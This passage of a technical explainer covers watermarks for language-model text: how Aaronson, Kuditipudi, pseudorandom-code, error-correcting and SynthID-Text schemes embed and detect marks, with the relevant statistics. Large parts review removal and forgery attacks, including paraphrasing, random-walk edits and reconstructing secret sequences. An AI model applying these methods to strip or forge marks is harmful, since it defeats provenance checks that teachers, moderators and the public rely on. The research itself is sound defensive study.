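The detector looks up the secret number r of each token in the text. A token that the rule picked tends to have an r close to 1. Its average is 1/(1 + p), where p is the probability the model gave the token, so it is 0.8 when p = 0.25, compared with 0.5 in unmarked text. Aaronson's score is the sum of −ln(1 − r) over the text. In unmarked text, each term has a mean and standard deviation of 1. In marked text, when the model chooses among k equally likely tokens, the mean rises to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which is 1.5 for two tokens and 2.9 for ten. With two equally likely tokens at every step, reaching an expected z of 4 takes 64 tokens, compared with 110 for the green list at δ = 2.

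Aaronson's own scheme gets the random numbers by hashing the previous few tokens. Kuditipudi and colleagues object that this can make a model repeat itself. They asked a chat model, Alpaca-7B, for 20 ideas for a paper title, hashing only the previous token. Items in such a list tend to end with the same token, such as a line break, so the next token got the same random numbers each time and the list became repetitive. Hashing the previous four tokens helped, but some of the output was still noticeably repetitive. A fixed sequence avoids this because each position has its own numbers.

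They also tried a version that is a correlation in the literal sense. It lays the tokens' probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, in a secret shuffled order, and the sequence supplies the point u that picks the token. A high u picks a token late in the order. The detector scales each token's place in the order to run from 0 to 1, subtracts ½ from both the place and u, multiplies them and adds up the products. From their analysis, the expected z for T tokens at the correct alignment works out as

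z = a√T,

where a is the average of 1 − p over the tokens written. This is the formula for a picture, with a in place of α/σ. In their tests a was 0.67 for OPT-1.3B, a small base model, and 0.28 for Alpaca-7B. A z of 4 therefore takes about 36 tokens from one and about 204 from the other. Aaronson's rule needs two to three times fewer tokens than this version to reach the same significance.

### Alignment by edit distance

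The flexible detector aligns a text with the secret sequence much as a spelling checker compares a misspelt word with a correct one. At each step, it can match the next token with the next element of the sequence and add the score for that pair. It can also skip an element, to allow for a deleted word, or skip a token, to allow for an inserted one. Each skip may carry a penalty.

Instead of trying every combination of skips, the program fills in a grid with one row per token and one column per element. Each cell holds the best score for everything up to that point and depends only on three neighbouring cells, so aligning 35 tokens with 35 elements takes 35², or 1,225, steps. The detector repeats this from every starting point, which takes about 314,000 steps for a sequence of 256 elements.

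A small penalty lets the detector follow more edits but also lets chance produce more good fits, which weakens the test when the sequence is long. No simple formula gives the distribution of the best score over so many overlapping alignments. Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore compare the true key with random ones. The detector runs the whole search with the true sequence and then again with, say, 5,000 fresh random sequences. The p-value is

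(1 + the number of random sequences that fit at least as well) / 5,001.

If the text is unmarked, the true sequence is like any other random sequence, so a p-value of 0.01 or less comes up at most 1% of the time. This guarantee holds for any language and any amount of repetition. It also accounts for the search, because every random sequence goes through the same search. But 5,000 random sequences can't produce a p-value below 1/5,001, so a false positive rate of one in a million would require about a million sequences.

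### How well it worked, and what the search cost

When OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B continued news-like texts, 35 tokens were enough to detect the watermark at p ≤ 0.01, even after random edits to 40–50% of them. These results are medians, so the watermark may have gone undetected in up to half of the texts. The flexible alignment made a large difference when tokens were inserted or deleted, but little when they were replaced. Lengthening the secret sequence from 64 to 4,096 elements increased the number of tokens needed for detection by only four to eight.

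The watermark was much harder to detect in chat answers. Only about a quarter of Alpaca-7B's answers, which had a median length of around 100 tokens, reached p ≤ 0.01. A green list with δ = 2 did noticeably better, largely because its bias pushed the model towards less predictable text.

Chao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models with Error Correcting Codes*, later tested the same method on stories, book reports and fake news from Llama-3-8B. It did worse than in the original tests, detecting only 30.5% of unedited 150-token texts at p ≤ 0.01. They used just 100 random sequences, so a text met that threshold only if the true sequence matched it better than all of them did, but a strong signal should manage that easily.

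The search is also slow. On a laptop, one flexible alignment with a sequence of 10,000 elements took 3.2 seconds, while the correlation version without skips took 0.004 seconds. Repeating the slower search with 5,000 random sequences would take about four and a half hours per text. To avoid that, the detector can store the scores of many unmarked texts and compare each new score with them.

The sequence must be long for different answers to use different parts of it. Each answer starts at a random place, and two answers that overlap share some of their random numbers. To make overlaps unlikely among T answers of m tokens, the sequence has to be much longer than mT². For ten answers of 100 tokens, mT² is 10,000. For a million answers it is 10¹⁴, and the same laptop would need about a thousand years to search a sequence of that length. Kuditipudi and colleagues still recommend about 256 elements,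 because they saw no loss of quality from reusing them.

### What a reused sequence gives away

Apart from any effect on quality, a reused sequence leaves a pattern in the output. Christ and Gunn (2024) point out in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* that, at any given position, the sequence pushes every answer in the same direction. A service can store several sequences and pick one at random for each answer, but the detector then has to search them all, so its work grows in proportion to their number. This limits how many sequences the service can use, and anyone with enough computing power and enough answers can still tell that the text is marked.

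An observer may also be able to estimate the secret sequence. Each token is more compatible with some values of its secret number than with others. One answer reveals little, but many answers that reuse the same numbers narrow down the possibilities. Someone with a good enough estimate can write new text that follows the sequence, and the detector will attribute that text to the key holder's system. No detection threshold prevents this kind of deliberate false positive, called forgery, because the forged text does correlate with the secret sequence.

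Reynolds, Obitayo and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Breaking Watermarks in Distortion-free Large Language Models*, demonstrated this with a very small model and a simplified watermark that chose between two groups of words at each step. Their forgeries passed the detector at about the same length as genuine text. Their method also uses the model's probabilities, which outsiders often can't see, so they have not yet shown that it works against a commercial service. An m-sequence would be even less secure, because the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm can reconstruct the whole sequence from a short error-free stretch. Watermarks without a fixed sequence can also be forged. *RLSpoofer* (2026) reports successful forgeries against six text watermarks without access to their internal workings.

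### Codes that look random every time

Christ and Gunn propose using a new code for every answer, with a hidden structure that all the codes share. They call this a *pseudorandom code*. For comparison, in the three-cell m-sequence from the first section, any bit plus the bits two and three places before it always adds up to an even number, a rule called a *parity check*. An m-sequence is insecure partly because the same check holds at every position, so anyone can find it.

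A pseudorandom code also has parity checks, but at secret, scattered places. One check might be that bits 12, 407 and 855 add up to an even number. For each answer, the software draws a new string of bits that satisfies the checks, then flips some bits at random. The key holder counts how many checks hold. About half hold in unrelated text, and more hold in marked text. An observer without the key faces the *learning parity with noise* problem, which means solving a large set of equations modulo two when some of the answers are wrong. The security proof assumes that this problem is hard.

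To put such a code into text, the software treats each token as a string of bits and writes one bit at a time. Suppose the model gives the next bit a 90% chance of being 1. If the code's bit is 1, the software writes a 1. If the code's bit is 0, the software writes a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2. Since the code's bits look like fair coin tosses, the software writes a 1 90% of the time, as it should, and the written bit matches the code 60% of the time. If the model gives 0 and 1 equal chances, the written bit always matches the code. If the model allows only one value, the written bit matches half the time and carries no signal. *New constructions of pseudorandom codes* (2024) describes the language model as a noisy channel that corrupts the randomness it uses. Later edits to the text add more noise.

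Hiding the structure makes it harder to detect. If each bit is wrong with probability e, a check on t bits holds with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2e)^t.

With 10% of the bits wrong, a three-bit check holds 76% of the time, and reaching a z-score of 4 takes about 61 independent checks. With 35% wrong, as in the thought experiment, the check holds only 51.4% of the time, and reaching the same score takes about 22,000. A code has fewer independent checks than bits, so the text would need more than 22,000 bits. Plain correlation with a known sequence would need about 178 bits.

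In return, Christ and Gunn can prove that without the key, no efficient test can distinguish marked answers from unmarked ones, however many a user collects. No fixed sequence offers this guarantee. The watermark therefore can't lower the quality of the text by any measure that a computer can calculate efficiently. Detection also survives random replacements at any constant rate below one half, and random deletions at any constant rate below one, if enough text remains. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (2024) uses the same kind of code in images.

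Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, list three weaknesses of earlier pseudorandom codes. First, the parity checks have to be small to survive errors, but an attacker can find small checks by brute force. With three-bit checks on 10,000 bits, there are only about 170 billion sets of positions to try. Second, the codes couldn't handle deliberately placed insertions and deletions unless each word had unrealistically high entropy. Real text has only about one bit per word. Third, an attacker who knew the detection key could remove the mark with very few changes.

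Christ and colleagues' new construction starts from Reed–Solomon codes, a standard family of error-correcting codes. It secretly shuffles the positions, relabels the symbols at each position, and adds random errors. The detector undoes the shuffling and relabelling, then uses the ordinary decoder to remove the errors. Security depends on a new conjecture that the result looks random, which follows from an older conjecture in cryptography. Christ and colleagues also show that all three steps are necessary, because omitting any one of them allows an attack on some codes.

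If the conjecture holds, the mark in a long enough text survives a constant rate of edits, even when the editor knows the key and chooses the most damaging places to edit. Making the detector public would then not help attackers remove the mark with fewer edits than that. In 1998, Petitcolas and colleagues thought that a mark anyone could check would need tamper-resistant hardware or a central service unless there was a breakthrough, and this result might be that breakthrough. However, the guaranteed edit rate shrinks with roughly the seventh power of the entropy per token, so halving the entropy divides the rate by about 128. The proof also concerns very long texts, so it can't be relied on to protect an ordinary paragraph.

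### An error-correcting code tied to the previous word

Chao and colleagues combine error correction with the green list's way of staying aligned. Their watermark represents each token of Llama-3-8B as a string of about 17 bits and writes a token in three steps:

1. It takes five bits of the previous token and combines them with five random bits from the key.
2. An error-correcting code expands this five-bit message to 12 bits.
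3. These 12 bits steer the first 12 bits of the new token, in the manner described above, and the model chooses the remaining bits as usual.

The detector decodes each token to five bits and compares them with the five that should follow the previous token. A text of 150 tokens gives 745 bit comparisons, five for each token after the first. About 372 bits would match by chance, with a standard deviation of 13.6, so a false positive rate of one in a million requires a threshold of about 438 matches.

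They compared their method with the green list and with a simple pseudorandom code in which each token's position determines its codeword. The table shows the share of 150-token texts detected at a false positive rate of one in a million.

| | Unedited | 20% of tokens replaced | 20% of tokens deleted | Translated into Russian and back | Paraphrased by the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting code tied to the previous token | 80% | 59% | 68% | 49% | 38% |
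| Pseudorandom code tied to position | 76% | 42% | 0% | 1% | 16% |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 86% | 50% | 64% | 36% | 32% |

Much as in the thought experiment, the position-based code copes moderately well with replaced tokens, because replacements don't shift the tokens that follow, but it fails when tokens are deleted. Christ and Gunn's theory includes a more elaborate construction for deletions, so this result doesn't refute it. Error correction helped only a little in the method that ties the code to the previous token. Without error correction, that method still detected 77% of unedited texts and 60% after deletions, so most of its resilience comes from the tie to the previous token.

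Error correction helps more when the watermark carries a message, such as a user number, because the detector must then get every bit right. *WeaveMark* (2026) gets ten votes from each token and originally assigned all ten to one bit of the encoded message. Spreading them over ten different bits raised the recovery rate for 16-bit messages from 3% to 26% at 50 tokens. Balancing the reliable and unreliable votes among the bits also raised the recovery rate, from 47% to 74% at 100 tokens.

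### A spread-spectrum mark for programs

A language model has little freedom when it writes a computer program, but a finished program can often be rewritten without changing what it does. Choi, Gao and Duan (2026), in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, use such rewrites to hide a 24-bit label, such as "gpt4", in Python files. A variable's name can take one of four styles, such as num_val or NumVal, so it carries two bits. An expression from any of eight equivalent pairs, such as a < b and b > a, carries one bit each time it occurs.

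Extra error-correcting bits bring the label to 32 bits or more, and a secret key scatters these bits over all the suitable places in the file. A typical medium-sized file has 21 suitable variables and 22 suitable expressions, which together provide 64 votes, or two per bit. If someone flips three votes, they will probably hit three different bits and leave each one tied. The error-correcting code can recover three tied bits more than 99% of the time. Adding up the votes for each bit is a small correlation, but two votes per bit provide far less gain than the tens of thousands of chips in a picture. The mark is also easier to notice than most, since a programmer may well spot an odd mixture of naming styles.

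Choi and colleagues tested 17 attacks. Five rename between 2 and 32 variables, eight rewrite every instance of one kind of expression, and four flip a random share of the places. The results depend strongly on the size of the file. With the 32-bit version, the detector recovered the label this often:

| Attack | Smallest files | Largest files |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 2 or 4 variables renamed | 98.4% | 100% |
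| 8 variables renamed | 1.6% | 99.6% |
| 16 variables renamed | 0% | 100% |
| 32 variables renamed | too few variables | 100% |
| Order of operands changed (a + b to b + a) | 41.6% | 81.6% |
| One of the other seven kinds of expression rewritten | 58–100% | 96–100% |
| 10% of places flipped at random | 9.8% | 94.1% |

Choi and colleagues report 97.6% after eight variable renamings and 94.1% after random flips in their abstract, but neither figure comes from the smallest files. The 97.6% also required a version with more error-correcting bits. In the smallest files, renaming eight variables is enough to erase the mark.

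The detector found no label in 1,750 unmarked files, or in 1,750 marked files when it used the wrong key. In theory, a particular label should appear by chance in about one in 17 million files (2²⁴). The test is consistent with that rate but too small to confirm it, because even an error rate of one in 600 could have produced no false positives in 1,750 files.

None of the 17 attacks adds unrelated lines of code. The detector numbers the places in the order they occur, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that inserted code can shift this numbering. Inserted code could therefore cause the same kind of misalignment as deleting a word from a text.

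In a separate test, five language models refactored the marked programs, reorganising them without changing what they do. The label survived in at most 1.6% of files with four of the models, and in 32.8% with the weakest, GPT-3.5-turbo, which left many names unchanged. No mark of this kind can survive a complete rewrite, because every feature that carries it can be changed without affecting what the program does. All five models are now old, and current ones presumably rewrite more thoroughly.

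### Why nobody seems to use an m-sequence

No published text watermark seems to steer a language model with a true m-sequence and detect it by correlation. No such watermark is well known for generated images or sound either, though an obscure one may exist. Two language-model watermarks use related techniques. *Lagrange Interpolation-Based Multi-Bit Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a linear feedback shift register, but only to produce the x-coordinates of points on a line. The line's two coefficients are the message, so any two correctly recovered points are enough to recover the message. *NSmark* (2024) multiplies a repeated signature by a pseudorandom sequence of +1s and −1s, as in spread-spectrum radio, but the signature marks the language model itself, not the text it generates.

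An m-sequence would add little to a text watermark. Its perfect correlation requires a complete cycle, which is broken when people quote, shorten or edit the text. Even with a complete cycle, the benefit would be as small as it is in pictures. In the thought experiment, using a random code instead would raise the noise at the wrong shifts only from 32 to about 33. Aaronson's rule also needs a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary at each step, but an m-sequence supplies only one bit. A cryptographic generator produces as many numbers as the rule needs with negligible computation, and a short stretch of its output doesn't reveal the rest.

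## Experiments on editing and paraphrasing watermarked text

In most text watermarks, a token still carries evidence after editing only if it and the h tokens before it are unchanged. If someone replaces a share e of the tokens at random, the part of the signal that survives is about

(1 − e)^(h+1),

and the z-score shrinks by the same factor. Because z grows with the square root of the length, getting the old z-score back takes more text, by the inverse square of that factor.

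| Tokens replaced | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% survives, 1.5 times the text | 73% survives, 1.9 times the text | 59% survives, 2.9 times the text |
| 30% | 49% survives, 4.2 times the text | 34% survives, 8.5 times the text | 17% survives, 35 times the text |
| 50% | 25% survives, 16 times the text | 13% survives, 64 times the text | 3% survives, 1,000 times the text |

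Suppose that 200 tokens are just enough for detection before any editing. After random replacement of 30% of the tokens, detection takes about 830 tokens with h = 1 and about 7,100 with h = 4, the length of a long magazine article. The affected tokens add noise but no signal.

The formula assumes scattered edits. Rewriting one block of 60 tokens in a 200-token text also replaces 30% of it, but only that block and the h tokens after it lose their colours. About 70% of the signal survives with h = 1 and 68% with h = 4. Revising one paragraph therefore weakens the watermark much less than changing the same number of words throughout the text, and its effect hardly depends on the window size h.

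Deletions and insertions have a similar effect. With h = 1, deleting 15% of the tokens at random should leave about 78% of the z-score. *ByteMark* (2026) tested five watermarks by deleting 15% of the words or inserting 15% extra random tokens. Four of them, including the green list, kept an AUC above 0.95. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is chance.) Detection weakened more for the fifth, ITS, which is Kuditipudi and colleagues' correlation with a fixed sequence, presumably because every insertion or deletion shifts the alignment.

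A detector with an AUC of 0.95 can still miss many marked texts when its false positive rate is low. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow normal distributions of equal width, their means are 2.3 standard deviations apart. The detector would then catch half of the marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%, and fewer than 3% of them at a rate of one in 100,000. With an AUC of 0.9, it would catch about 30% at the first rate and less than 1% at the second.

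In *VOW*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test a green-list watermark that lets people check a text without showing it to the key holder. In one test, they replaced 30% of the nouns, verbs and similar words with synonyms. Given enough text, the detector still found more than 85% of the marked answers at a nominal false positive rate of 1%. Of their versions with h = 1, 2 and 4, h = 1 kept the most signal and h = 4 the least, as the arithmetic predicts.

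But a small h also makes the green lists easier to infer, because there are fewer contexts to learn. An editor who has inferred them could reduce the number of green tokens to chance level in a text of any length, whereas editing without that knowledge only dilutes the signal.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed a hash to soften this trade-off, which uses only the smallest of several values, but it seems to raise the false positive rate. Luan and colleagues tested a million unmarked texts with a threshold meant to give 10 false positives, and counted 136 with this hash and 10 with the plain h = 1 version.

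### The rewriting experiments of 2023

In 2023, it seemed that a detector could overcome paraphrasing if it had enough text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated watermarked continuations of web pages with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using h = 1, γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. They then paraphrased the continuations with GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and separately with an 11-billion-parameter paraphrasing model that Krishna and colleagues had published earlier that year.

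Before rewriting, the AUC was above 0.999. Rewriting lowered it by 0.05 to 0.15 for texts of around 200 tokens. For 600-token texts, the AUC stayed above 0.9, although GPT-3.5 tended to summarise them and cut them to about 300 tokens.

People were better at removing the mark than either program. Fourteen graduate students rewrote marked answers to questions from Reddit, trying to erase the watermark while keeping the meaning and length. The three best performers each won a $100 gift certificate. The detector still found the mark, but it needed about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of one in 100,000.

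Kirchenbauer and colleagues give two reasons why the mark lasted so long. Names, long words and stock phrases tend to survive rewriting, and each one that spans a few tokens preserves a little of the code. Even a small surplus of green tokens also adds up eventually. If the green share is (1 + ε) times what chance would give, the number of tokens needed to reach a given z-score is

T = z²(1 − γ)/(γε²).

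A false positive rate of one in 100,000 requires a z-score of about 4.3. Putting 4.3 and T = 800 into the formula gives ε ≈ 0.26, so about 32% of the tokens in a typical human rewrite were green, instead of 25%.

Under this formula, halving the surplus quadruples the length needed for detection, and few emails, reviews or homework answers reach even 800 tokens. Some texts also needed more tokens than the average. By the bell-curve estimate above, a detector with an AUC of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 1% would miss around 70% of the rewritten texts.

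### Marked passages inside human writing

People often paste a few paragraphs from a chatbot into their own documents. The watermark remains intact in those paragraphs but is diluted across the whole document. Suppose 150 tokens come from a model with a strong watermark, where the ±1 colours average 0.6. On their own, these tokens give z = 0.6 × √150, or 7.3. In a 600-token document, they contribute the same sum, but the noise comes from all 600 tokens, so z is 0.6 × 150/√600, or 3.7.

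Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore wrote a detector that computes the z-score of every continuous stretch of text and reports the highest. In the example, it would find the stretch that scores about 7.3. But a 600-token document contains about 180,000 stretches, and guarding against chance matches among them can raise the threshold for a one-in-a-million false positive rate from 4.75 to as much as 6.8. The passage would still usually exceed this threshold, but only narrowly. In their tests, this detector did much better than the ordinary one when only a tenth of a 1,000-token text was watermarked.

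The results for documents that were one-quarter marked are harder to interpret. The paper's introduction gives an AUC above 0.95 for 150 marked tokens inserted into a 600-token passage, but the detailed results include AUCs below 0.85 at 600 tokens and below 0.7 at 200. The difference presumably comes from the choice of detector and from whether the marked text was in one piece or three.

They also compared watermarking with a defence proposed by Krishna and colleagues, in which the provider stores everything its model writes and searches this archive for similar text. Searching the archive detected paraphrased texts at least as well as the watermark did, because a paraphrase keeps the meaning. It did worse on short excerpts of model text in long human-written documents, because the surrounding text makes the whole document less similar to anything in the archive.

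Later work tries to find the exact boundaries of the watermarked passages. *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (2025) tested several such methods on mixed texts and found that performance dropped when the share of human edits rose from 10% to 25%.

### What recent tests find

Newer tests are much less favourable to watermarks than those of 2023. *Watermark under Fire* (2024) ran a wide range of attacks on text from three models, at a false positive rate of 1%. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) summarises the results, reporting that moderate paraphrasing cut detection of SynthID-Text, the watermark in Google's Gemini, from 99.8% to 49.8%. After a single rewrite by ChatGPT, detection was below 30% for all ten watermarks. Results also depended heavily on which model wrote the text. Under the same attack, the detector caught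 86% of green-list texts from one model and 33% from another.

Luan and colleagues watermarked a small Qwen model's answers to questions that ask for simple explanations, then had GPT-3.5 and the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna rewrite them. Without rewriting, their detector caught 99.4% of 200-token texts at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. After rewriting by either model, it caught fewer than 10% at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, whether h was 1, 2 or 4. That corresponds to an expected z-score of about 1 or less. None of the other watermarks they tested remained reliably detectable either.

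A better rewriter can't fully explain the change since 2023, because GPT-3.5 alone pushed detection below 10%. When Luan and colleagues reused the earlier paraphrasing set-up, the green lists still had lower AUCs than Kirchenbauer and colleagues had reported. The watermarked text was different, however, and chat answers tend to carry less signal than continuations of web pages. Much of the remaining difference comes from reporting detection at a fixed threshold instead of the AUC.

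Tamim and Khan's own experiment gives an even worse result, but the evidence is thin. A small language model paraphrased texts with three kinds of watermark. Of the 200 paraphrases whose originals the detectors had recognised, 199 lost the mark. But these 200 came from only 20 originals, each paraphrased several times. The detectors had missed the other 70 of the 90 marked texts before paraphrasing, so most of the marks were weak from the start.

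Some designers try to make the code depend on meaning instead of exact words. *PASA* (2026) derives the code from a list of numbers representing the text's meaning, so a synonym often leaves the code unchanged. Its tests used the paraphraser of Krishna and colleagues, set to reorder words to varying degrees. Watermarks tied to exact tokens became much harder to detect, while PASA's remained more detectable. *SAMark* (2026), another meaning-based design, compared milder and heavier paraphrasing at a false positive rate of 1%. In one comparison, SynthID's detection rate fell from 23.8% under milder paraphrasing to 10.4% under heavier paraphrasing, while SAMark's barely changed. Both papers report tests of their own methods, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

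### Translation and repeated rewriting

Translation replaces almost every token, including the context that determined the code. After a one-way translation, little can remain except names and numbers. Translating the text back restores some of the original wording, but in tests by Chao and colleagues, a round trip through Russian still cut detection of the green list by more than half. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) conclude from published tests that text watermarks largely survive light editing but not translation, and that paraphrasing by a second model weakens them substantially. According to their article, Anthropic describes a similar limit for Claude, between light editing and a complete rewrite.

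Losses from repeated paraphrasing multiply. If each rewrite preserved half of the remaining signal, three rewrites would leave an eighth, and detection would require 64 times as much text. In practice, the losses should slow after the first round or two, because names and fixed phrases that survive one rewrite are likely to survive the next. Researchers have begun to build detectors for repeatedly paraphrased text. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) uses passages of 300 to 1,500 tokens that a program has paraphrased up to eight times, and its detector receives a single version of each passage without the earlier ones.

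### An argument that no watermark can resist removal

All of these experiments concern particular watermarks, so a better design might still escape. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that none can. They call a watermark *strong* if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without noticeably lowering the quality of the text. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if an attacker has two things:

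- a judge of quality, which can tell whether a changed text is still at least as good an answer to the prompt as the original;
- a way of making small random changes that preserves quality reasonably often and that can, over many steps, reach the whole range of good answers.

The proof models the attack as a random walk. The attacker makes a small change, keeps it if the judge approves, discards it otherwise, and repeats. After enough steps the walk has *mixed*, meaning that the text is effectively a random draw from all the good answers and no longer depends on where the walk began. The final text therefore has no connection with the key, and the detector flags it only as often as it flags unmarked text. If the false positive rate is one in 100,000, the attacker fails about once in 100,000 tries. The argument applies to every watermark, including secret-key watermarks and any invented in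 the future.

The attack is judged by a generous standard, since the final text only has to be as good as the original and can say something else. If the prompt asked for an essay, any essay that would earn the same grade counts as a success. A journalist who wants to disguise the source of a particular article has a harder task.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a practical version of their attack on text from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green list, from 8.2 to 1.5 for the version with a single fixed list, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for the watermark of Kuditipudi and colleagues. After the attack, even a detector that accepted 5% false positives would have missed a typical text. GPT-4 compared the attacked texts with the originals on a scale from −1 to +1. Among texts that had lost the watermark, the average scores were between −0.07 and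 −0.09, a slight preference for the originals.

### Testing the two assumptions

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions and found them doubtful. To measure mixing, they took two answers to the same prompt, let a program change one up to 1,000 times, and asked a language model which answer the edited text came from. If the walk had mixed, the model would have been right about half the time. It was right in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models answered the rest correctly.

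This is good evidence that the walks had not mixed, but it is weaker evidence of the watermark's robustness than it seems. Mixing is sufficient to remove a watermark, but not necessary. Replacing half of a story's tokens may leave it recognisably the same story, yet it removes 97% of the signal from a watermark with h = 4. They also object that there may be no path of good texts from one story to a completely different one, but an attacker doesn't need a completely different story to remove the watermark.

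Their second finding, that automatic judges of text quality make frequent errors, is a more serious obstacle. They collected human judgements on 795 edited texts and compared them with the verdicts of automatic judges. The best automatic judge, a specially trained version of GPT-4o, had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and mistaken approvals) of 77%. These errors add up over a long series of changes. When they ran the full attack on three watermarks with a cheaper judge, the attack removed the mark from 26% of texts on average. The estimate fell to about 10% after human reviewers rejected the texts that had become worse.

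These averages understate what an attacker could do, because they cover 21 combinations of watermark and editing method, including several that hardly ever worked, and an attacker would choose a better one. The most successful combination removed the mark from 75% of texts, or 49% after human review. It targeted a meaning-based watermark intended to resist paraphrasing. Repeated paraphrasing of whole documents removed each of the three marks in about 45% of cases, or between 14% and 18% after review. The reviews were small, covering at most 20 texts per combination. The green-list figures are also hard to interpret, because the table gives an average score of 0.28 before the attack, which is far too low for a detectable z-score.

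The judges in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and Zhang and colleagues had predicted that their assumptions would become easier to satisfy as models improved. Luan and colleagues tested single rewrites, which also worked without a long walk or a judge at every step. They checked that the rewrites stayed close to the original meaning, but they didn't ask people whether the writing was as good. Several tests have now established that rewriting removes the mark, so the unresolved question is mostly how much it lowers the quality of the text.

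### Guarantees against a limited number of edits

A watermark provably survives if the editor can change only a limited number of words. For example, a green-list text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5 and h = 1 needs 129 green tokens to reach a z-score of 4. Suppose it has 160. Replacing one token can change its own colour and the next token's, so each replacement removes at most two green tokens. After any 15 replacements, at least 130 remain and the watermark is still detected, even if the editor knows the key and chooses the most damaging places. Random replacements do much less damage, and it would take about 60 of them to bring the expected z-score down to 4.

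*Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text via Error Correction Code* (Qu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) proves a guarantee of this type for a watermark that carries a message, such as a user number. The method adds error-correcting bits to the message, and each token provides evidence about one pseudorandomly chosen bit of the encoded message. The guarantee covers insertions, deletions and replacements, and the method can calculate a separate limit for each text.

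In tests, the detector recovered a 12-bit message exactly from 98.4% of 200-token texts, compared with 85.6% for an earlier method. Inserting 50 tokens into each text lowered the rates to 90.8% and 58.4%.

This proof is consistent with the impossibility argument because Qu and colleagues limit the number of edits, while Zhang and colleagues limit only the loss of quality. A full paraphrase preserves most of the quality but changes most of the tokens, so it exceeds any realistic edit limit. Zhang and colleagues call a watermark with this kind of guarantee *weak* and accept that it can be useful.

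### Whether an easily removed mark is worth having

In *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) goes further than Zhang and colleagues. He argues that anyone with even a fairly weak unmarked language model can ask it to paraphrase the text. If providers also offer a free public detector, users can keep adjusting the wording until the detector finds no watermark. And if European rules require watermarks to be interoperable, providers may have to publish how they work, which Goedecke considers incompatible with a method that depends on obscurity.

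Recent experiments support the first point in the case of people who deliberately try to remove a mark. The second point is stronger than it may seem. Limiting queries protects an image detector against an attacker who needs one query for every chip of the code, but a writer who only wants to know when to stop rewriting may need fewer than ten. The third point is weak because these watermarks depend on a secret key, not a secret method. Nemecek and colleagues similarly argue that publishing the settings, such as how strongly a provider applies the mark, wouldn't make removal easier, because the rewriting attacks that succeed don't use them.

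Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would mark their text, and within days many people were offering removal tools. According to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026), these tools often removed only metadata or hidden characters, which leaves a watermark in the choice of words intact. One developer admitted that their tool's rewriting function did not work yet. Nemecek and colleagues note that one such tool collected more than 10,000 stars on the software site GitHub within a week, without any published evidence that it worked.

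Kirchenbauer and colleagues answered the general objection in 2023 by arguing that machine-written text is mostly undetectable without a watermark, and that a watermark forces people to make an effort to hide it. Zhang and colleagues likewise expect weak marks to make cheating and misinformation more expensive or inconvenient, and to help keep generated text out of training data. A company that filters web pages for training mostly deals with people who have no reason to remove the mark, but a teacher, or a moderator looking for organised spam, deals with people who do have a reason and can paraphrase the text in seconds.

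The effort needed also depends on how many unmarked models are available. About 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, have signed a European code of practice on marking AI-generated content, according to Nemecek and colleagues. If the large commercial models all mark their text, paraphrasing a passage with one of them may replace the first watermark with a second. People could still paraphrase text with an unmarked model on their own computers. Detectors would also have to check for every provider's key, since the providers currently share no detection system.

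## SynthID-Text in Gemini and Claude

Google has watermarked text from its chatbot Gemini with SynthID-Text since 2024, and Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would use a version of it. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which chooses each word through a knockout tournament.

### A tournament between candidate words

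To choose each token, the software hashes the previous four tokens together with the key, much as a green-list watermark does. It uses the hash to generate several lists, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a random-looking score of 0 or 1. It then draws candidates from the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may be drawn several times. The software pairs the candidates and keeps the one in each pair with the higher score on the first list, breaking ties at random. It then pairs the winners and compares them on the second list, and so on until one candidate is left.

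With three lists, or layers, the tournament needs eight candidates. Suppose that after "The soup was" the draw produces "hot" four times, "cold" twice, and "delicious" and "salty" once each, and that the lists give them these scores:

| Token | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cold | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| delicious | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| salty | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The tournament could then go like this:

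| Layer | Matches | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | hot–cold, hot–hot, delicious–hot, cold–salty | cold, hot, delicious, cold |
| 2 | cold–hot, delicious–cold | cold (by coin toss), delicious |
| 3 | cold–delicious | cold |

The next token is "cold", although "hot" started with half of the places. If the previous four tokens had been different, the lists would have been different too, and "hot" might have won.

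The detector looks up the scores of each token in the text, which for "cold" are 1, 0 and 1, and averages them all without replaying the tournament. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text, because a score of 1 helps a word win the tournament.

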